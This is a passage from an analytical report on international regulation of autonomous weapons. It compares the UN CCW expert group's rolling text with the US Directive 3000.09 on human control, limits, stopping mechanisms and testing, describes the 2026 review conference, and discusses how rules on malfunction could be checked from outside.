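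Britain has gone further than most in setting up internal checks. Under a 2024 Ministry of Defence policy, each large defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence. But the ministry described the policy as in many respects an "ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply, and they may adapt requirements they cannot meet.

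The public can check little of this. The second part of the policy, which contains the risk assessment guidance, is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a British toolkit on military AI. The ministry published a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), from the perspective of its senior officers for responsible AI. As the ministry's own account, the report is weaker evidence than an outside audit like the one American auditors published in October 2026.

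Even less is public about China. Mako writes that China has a treaty duty to review the legality of new weapons but offers "precious little visibility" into those reviews, and adds that other major powers also share little about the autonomous weapons they are building. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Chinese forces can really suspend their weapons at any time. An engineer who examined a captured drone might find a stop command in its software, but could not learn from the drone whether its operators had ever practised using the command or, if the command did not work under jamming, who had approved the weapon anyway.

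## Human control and malfunction in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Three expert meetings led states to set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Both the group and the convention's parties decide by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a text. In September 2026 the experts still agreed on a detailed set of safeguards. Two months later the parties gave them two years to develop an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

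### The guiding principles of 2019

The convention's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Some only set the terms of the discussion, for instance that the law of war applies to these weapons and that policy should not treat machines as if they were human. Four have some bearing on failure:

- People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
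- Human-machine interaction should ensure that forces use the weapons lawfully, and its form depends on the weapon and the situation.
- States that develop or buy new weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and false data.
- Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.

The principles do not limit how long or how far a weapon may search, or require any means of stopping it. The United States could endorse them without changing Directive 3000.09, which was already more detailed on testing, training and hacking.

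### From the rolling text to a consensus report

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, introduced a working draft in 2024, which diplomats call the rolling text because he kept revising it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists versions of it from December 2025 and June 2026, as well as two drafts of a final report and the report itself. The report's official adoption date is 4 September 2026, but the chair had proposed stopping the clock, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day.

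The December version of the Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025) lists the proposed safeguards. Negotiators reworded several of them in September. Human Rights Watch calls the final report "significantly watered down". Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had demanded at the last minute, according to the UN's transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

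The largest known deletion is a paragraph that would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In the 3 September session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it is treaty language. He removed the paragraph because replacing "shall" with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Without the paragraph, the group's text contains much less about manufacturers that sell unreliable weapons to foreign armies.

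### Which weapons the text covers

The rolling text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It covers them even if a person set the target parameters beforehand, so it includes the radar-hunting munition without a data link.

Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair recorded how the group understood this description. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the description depends on what a system "is capable of", and the group had declined to adopt wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. This is wider than the American exemption from senior review, which depends on how the weapon is intended to work. A weapon with an autonomous mode would fall within the UN description even if its crews never used that mode.

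The two texts are closer on target groups. The chair said a "specific group of targets" means one chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If the system chooses objects from a general class, such as tanks, the weapon is covered. The 2023 directive makes almost the same distinction, but neither text makes clear what a swarm may do once a targeted formation has scattered.

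### The safeguards compared

The group adopted its final report by consensus, but the report sets out elements of a possible instrument and is not binding. States also attached different meanings to the words they accepted. The table compares the December clauses with the September negotiations and the American directive.

| Safeguard | Rolling text, December 2025 | Negotiations in September 2026 | US directive of 2023 |
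|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Agreed as "control and human judgment"; its meaning is disputed | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
| Predictability | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Prohibitions kept in the last draft; states differed on how certain a forecast must be | Tests must give sufficient confidence |
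| Limits | Target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Disputed: whether all are compulsory, and whether to count engagements | Time, area and other constraints |
| Changes in flight | The system cannot significantly modify its mission by itself | Türkiye recorded a permissive reading | No separate clause |
| Stopping | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Disputed: whether people must be able to act throughout | Operators can stop supervised weapons; others must stop at their limits |
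| Testing | Tests and realistic simulations | Effects must be capable of being understood | Realistic trials, and retesting after changes |
| Automation bias | Prevent and mitigate it as much as possible | Safeguards on bias kept in the last draft | No separate clause; training and clear interfaces |

### Judgment, control and the order of the words

The December text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the chair had just moved this phrase from the part on existing law to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons. By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". In another September session transcribed by the United Nations, Israel said the word order mattered because it thought the older phrase encouraged people to read it as requiring continuous human control over the weapon.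 Israel wanted to allow human judgment to be exercised through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

The new wording is close to the American position. It does not require a person to approve or watch each strike, as Türkiye said explicitly before the report was final. Bangladesh warned that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural", and that fairly describes the control of a commander who launches a weapon because someone else has certified it.

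Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. The example is strong for a ship's gun but much weaker for a drone that searches for 40 minutes, where people can't intervene because the drone lacks a data link that its designers could have included.

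### Predictability

The December text prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". The directive has no such ban. It addresses unpredictability through testing and lets officials decide how much confidence is enough.

Singapore pointed out that the law requires commanders to make a reasonable forecast, not a perfect one, and Canada suggested the words "reasonably anticipated". Few would disagree with that standard, but it is harder to settle what the commander has to predict. If trials reliably show that one in five of a munition's strikes will hit the wrong transmitter, a commander can anticipate the error rate without knowing which strikes will go wrong or what will be there when they do. A manufacturer and a critic could therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the weapon is predictable.

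### Limits on targets, time and area

The rolling text goes further than the directive by limiting the number of engagements, which caps the mistakes a weapon can make within its permitted time and area. The chair's September draft left this limit out. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it, and the ICRC argued that it gave users concrete guidance about scale.

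The ICRC also wanted to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge, by contrast, becomes a lawful target only through its use, purpose or location. If an enemy convoy is crossing when a commander launches a drone, the convoy may have gone by the time the drone arrives, and a bus may have taken its place. The software can recognise a bridge but may be unable to determine whether it is still a military objective.

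The text gives no figure for any of these limits. The ICRC noted that it sets no maximum area or duration, and argued for that reason against weakening the measures further. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options. Canada, by contrast, did not think states had to apply all the measures together. Under Canada's reading, a state could set a time limit without limiting the number of engagements.

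Another December clause would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during use. This is the closest the text comes to a rule on lost communications, but like the French mission framework, it restrains a jammed drone only if the commander has described the target narrowly. In September the chair preferred "material" to words such as "substantially", which he found ambiguous, but "material" sets no threshold either. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the measures do not preclude autonomous functions within parameters a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Self-protection is the more worrying of the two because it could include shooting at something nobody selected.

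### Stopping a weapon or making it harmless

Under the December text, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner" and/or that it has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a munition that nobody can contact would comply if a timer disarmed it after its search. Older treaties have a similar requirement for stray mines and torpedoes.

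The UN text has one advantage over the Pentagon directive, which requires a weapon at its limits to end the engagement but not to become harmless. The directive is stricter on supervised weapons. It requires that operators be able to stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, while the UN clause would let a designer install a self-destruct device instead of a stop control. "Timely" is also undefined, and for an automatic gun it would have to mean within a second or two.

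### Testing, training and automation bias

The testing clause calls for trials and "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments, but lacks the directive's detail on adaptive enemies, hacking or new operating states. Modifications that significantly affect targeting need a review, but only of whether the weapon still complies with the law of war, so an update could pass the review even if a software tester would reject it.

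The chair weakened the related duty to make sure that people understand a weapon. He said understanding is "difficult to ensure", so the September draft requires only that the weapon's use and effects can be understood. A good manual might meet that standard even if no operator had read it. The directive is stricter because the military services must certify that operators are trained.

The rolling text refers directly to the danger of automation bias, which the directive addresses only indirectly. The clause on automation bias does not specify which measures states should take, and training is covered separately, as instruction in a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Another clause recommends understandable interfaces to reduce "unintended engagements", a term the directive also uses. It does not call for feedback on system status, which crews lacked in several friendly-fire incidents.

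Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the measures on interfaces and training but said that real accountability also requires meaningful human control. In a second statement, *Box IV* (2026), the campaign asked for the testing and training provisions to become legal requirements. The December text lists them as steps that states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations.

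### The Red Cross position and the case for existing law

The ICRC, whose work includes promoting the law of war, has called since 2021 for a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. States would restrict all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting their targets and the duration, area and scale of their use.

The first ban follows from an attacker's legal duties. Someone planning a strike must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Each duty requires some idea of what the weapon will do. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the ICRC's warning that it is harder to comply with the law when a weapon's effects are difficult to predict and limit.

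The ICRC told the September session that the law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon system directly, but that they must control its effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. Its position is closer to that of the United States than campaigners' slogans suggest, since both accept that people can exercise control before launch. They disagree about whether some weapons should be illegal however carefully a commander plans.

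The legal argument for the second ban is that a person's status can change quickly and is not always obvious. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at once, and a farmer with a rifle may never have been a fighter. Software would have to detect these differences from posture, clothing and behaviour. The argument applies to some extent to vehicles too, because a crew can abandon its tank, but few civilian vehicles look like tanks. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine process determine who dies.

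Russia disagreed at the September preparatory meeting, saying that the law of war already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It said that states should choose their own forms of human control and claimed that autonomous weapons could greatly reduce the harm from armed force. Türkiye accepted the experts' text on the understanding that references to control and judgment create no new legal standard.

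States adopted the convention's protocols on mines and blinding lasers because general rules had left too much to individual armies. A treaty on autonomous weapons that only repeated existing law would add little, but the same argument would have counted against those protocols. The gap in existing law is widest on malfunction. The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, but it sets no maximum failure rate or search time and does not require a self-destruct device. In the American view, accidental harm from a malfunction does not in itself violate the law. A state could follow every existing rule and still field a weapon that fails far more often than its neighbours would tolerate.

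The UN human rights office fears that criminals and armed groups will obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Such groups would be unlikely to obey a treaty, so controls on manufacture and transfer would matter most, but the experts dropped their paragraph on those controls.

### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a few opponents cannot block its resolutions. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement that Anews quoted.

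That is 84 percent of the UN's 193 members, but these resolutions are not binding, and a vote to negotiate "an instrument" does not commit a government to a binding one. Fewer states were willing to go further and negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 in August, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference. The experts had recommended that the parties endorse the safeguards and decide by consensus how to continue. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

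The talks ended on 21 November with a weaker outcome. The experts' previous task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They now have two years to elaborate the instrument itself, again by consensus. Anews reports that they will also make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The choice of verb may make little difference during drafting, because diplomats will argue over the same clauses either way. It matters at the end, because even if the experts finish a text in 2028, a single party could still refuse to make it binding.

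Reports differ on which states resisted binding rules. Yeni Şafak, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day, while American delegates hesitated over a treaty but looked for a compromise. It says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, but also lists Britain, France and Germany among those who preferred a non-binding agreement. France's inclusion in that list fits poorly with its earlier call for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swissinfo estimate that nearly 100 states support new law, while Antena 3 puts the number at more than 100.

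Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Switzerland's foreign ministry also welcomed the mandate. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

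For the first time, the experts' task is to produce an instrument, and they start with agreed language on most of the safeguards. But the consensus rule that weakened the text in September still applies, and the same governments will take part. States that lose patience could write a treaty outside these talks, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States probably would not.

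### Checking a rule on malfunction from outside

Under the December text, states should set up internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law of war, but the text does not provide for inspections. A malfunction may not break any law, so an army could leave near misses that would reveal a fault early out of its reports. Türkiye also stated for the record that nothing in the final report requires states to share source code or training data, which an outside inspector would most want to see.

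Evidence from the battlefield would seldom show why a strike happened. If a drone destroys a bus, the crater looks much the same whether the software failed, an operator chose the wrong vehicle or someone ordered the attack. A government could blame a malfunction for a deliberate strike, or enemy jamming for a malfunction. Investigators would need the weapon's records, which the explosion may have destroyed.

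If a treaty set a maximum failure rate, inspectors could test a sample of weapons against it before a war. If the treaty allowed 10 percent of self-destruct devices to fail, 29 successes in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that a model met the limit. A limit of one failure in 1,000 would require about 3,000 successes in a row, which is more than many armies' entire stock of a large munition. Engineers can test a timer repeatedly on a bench without destroying anything, but this would not show whether the explosive works.

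Software is harder to verify because an army can replace it after the inspectors leave. A partial solution is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a program and changes if anyone alters the program. A state could deposit the hash of its approved software with an outside body without revealing the software. If investigators later recovered a weapon intact and could read its memory, they could calculate the hash of its software and compare it with the deposited one. A match would show that the army had used the declared version, but not that the version was safe. The state would also have to deposit a new hash after every update.

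Physical limits are the easiest to check. An inspector can measure a battery, count missiles or confirm that a gun has end-stops without seeing any code. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has power for 40 minutes cannot search for an hour, whatever its software allows. But it could still reach any point within about 67 kilometres of its launch point, an area of some 14,000 square kilometres. If its commander had permitted a search of only 400 square kilometres, the munition could reach an area 35 times as large, and only its software would keep it within the permitted area.
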